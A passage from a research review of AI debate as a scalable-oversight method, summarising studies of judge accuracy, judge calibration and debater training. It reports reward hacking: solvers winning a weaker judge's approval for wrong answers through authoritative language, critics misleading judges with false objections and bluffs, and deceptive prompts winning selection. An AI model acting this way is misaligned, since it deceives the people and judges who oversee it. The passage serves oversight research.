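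Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by giving the persuasive style to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. The researchers tested four styles: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, and wording that anchors readers to an early impression. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

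Suppose judges choose correctly in 60% of plain debates. A shift of 8.6 points would raise this to 68.6% if only the right side used the style, and lower it to 51.4% if only the wrong side did. If both sides used it equally well, the effects might cancel out. The measured shift is probably larger than a typical attempt at the style would produce, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had moved at least one of six model judges toward the side using it and moved none away. They did not test stated certainty, so its effect on human judges in a debate could be smaller or larger.

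### How sure judges are after a debate

Debate also affects the judge's confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. The table covers 448 sessions of each kind, and its last row is calculated from the accuracy figures above it.

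| | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Judges' accuracy after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score of judges' confidence after | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Brier score if judges had always stated that final accuracy | 0.210 | 0.240 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so people who heard a debate had more accurate confidence than those who heard one adviser. Those with one adviser scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Even after a debate, judges would have scored better by always saying 70%, because they were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Their ratings may still have separated right judgements from wrong ones, but a listener would have had to recalibrate them before using them.

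The single adviser's influence helps explain the poor result. When the adviser contradicted judges who were wrong, 75% of them switched to the right answer, but 51% of the judges who were right gave up their answer when it contradicted them. Judges were more likely to switch when the adviser was right, but not by enough to make up for the number it misled.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after a debate, with no beliefs assigned to the models.

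| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, ending about 9 points below those who heard a debate. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so the improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence than the comparison between the groups.

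Most of the models answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left them less room to improve, so their mixed results don't show that they are worse judges than people. The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, but barely changed that of the other three large models. However, a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may simply be following its instructions, which weakens this test.

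People's confidence in their judgements after a debate was informative. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of the roughly one quarter made with at least 85% confidence. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for unweighted votes. A judge's confidence can therefore be useful even if the debaters' confidence is not, since the judge gains nothing by exaggerating.

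### What training teaches debaters

Training gives debaters many opportunities to learn what sways a judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge supplies the reward, so the model in training may learn to win the judge's approval without getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Kenton and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with and without a critic. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. The judge did not learn from the results. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes gave a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic and received the remaining share, which would be 0.25 in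 this example.

The solver trained without a critic soon learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, partly through authoritative language and misleading comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The later decline matters more than the small difference between the peaks, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

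The researchers measured the judge's performance by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the uncertainty about an answer that the verdict explains, which equals the judge's resolution divided by the uncertainty term. For example, a drop in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut that share from 36% to 9%. The correlation declined steadily when the solver worked alone but stayed stable for much longer when there was a critic.

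This success depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, its objections became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The judge's verdicts were then as uninformative as if it had accepted every solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. However, the limit may leave the critic too few words to explain a subtle error.

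The judge was easier to mislead when the researchers stopped it from reasoning at length. The critic then mostly bluffed, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the judge that could reason at length, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive. Gould, Martin and colleagues likewise found in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) that longer debates made judges harder to exploit. They generated several responses and kept the best instead of training the debaters. Optimising the critic as well as the solver made no clear difference to their results, whereas Kenton and colleagues' fixed critics did no better than no critic. The two methods differ too much for these results to settle how important it is to train the critic.

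Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections, and the reward hacking got worse. Wells's team used Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its reasoning to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. These differences may explain the different results, but neither team isolated their effects. Both teams found that a critic can improve the solver's answers, and that this doesn't make the critic honest.

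In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate by training language models on questions about long texts. The agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find an equilibrium even if the rewards support it. They describe an estimator that evaluates competing provers, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimator is one of the two debaters. Their results therefore show that such a protocol is difficult to put into practice, but they don't contradict the theorem.

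Results from other methods suggest that practice in persuasion can help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first gains in judge accuracy from training debaters, after earlier attempts had failed. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the debaters' prompts instead of training the models, repeatedly discarding prompts that lost debates and varying those that won. In one run, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. But to measure accuracy, they gave both debaters the same prompt, so neither side had a persuasive advantage. They also kept one family of deliberately poor prompts, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, prompts based on deception overtook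 those based on rational argument in the last two rounds of selection.

These studies mostly measured verdicts, and some also measured how sure the judges were.

| Study | Debaters' stated confidence | Judges' confidence | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Khanna | fixed by instructions | measured | measured |
| Liu and colleagues (detective stories) | not measured | measured | measured |
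| Rahman and colleagues | not measured | measured | measured |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | not measured | measured | measured |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | not measured | not measured | measured |
| Kenton and colleagues | not measured | not measured | measured |
| Reedi and colleagues | not measured | not measured | measured |

Prasad and Nguyen recorded debaters' private bets on winning, but those debates had no right answers. The best clue to how training affects stated confidence is therefore Kenton and colleagues' description of the models' language. The lone solver became more authoritative, and critics with a 150-word limit became more emphatic. That suggests the debaters learned to sound surer when that was rewarded, but it doesn't show whether they sounded less sure when wrong.
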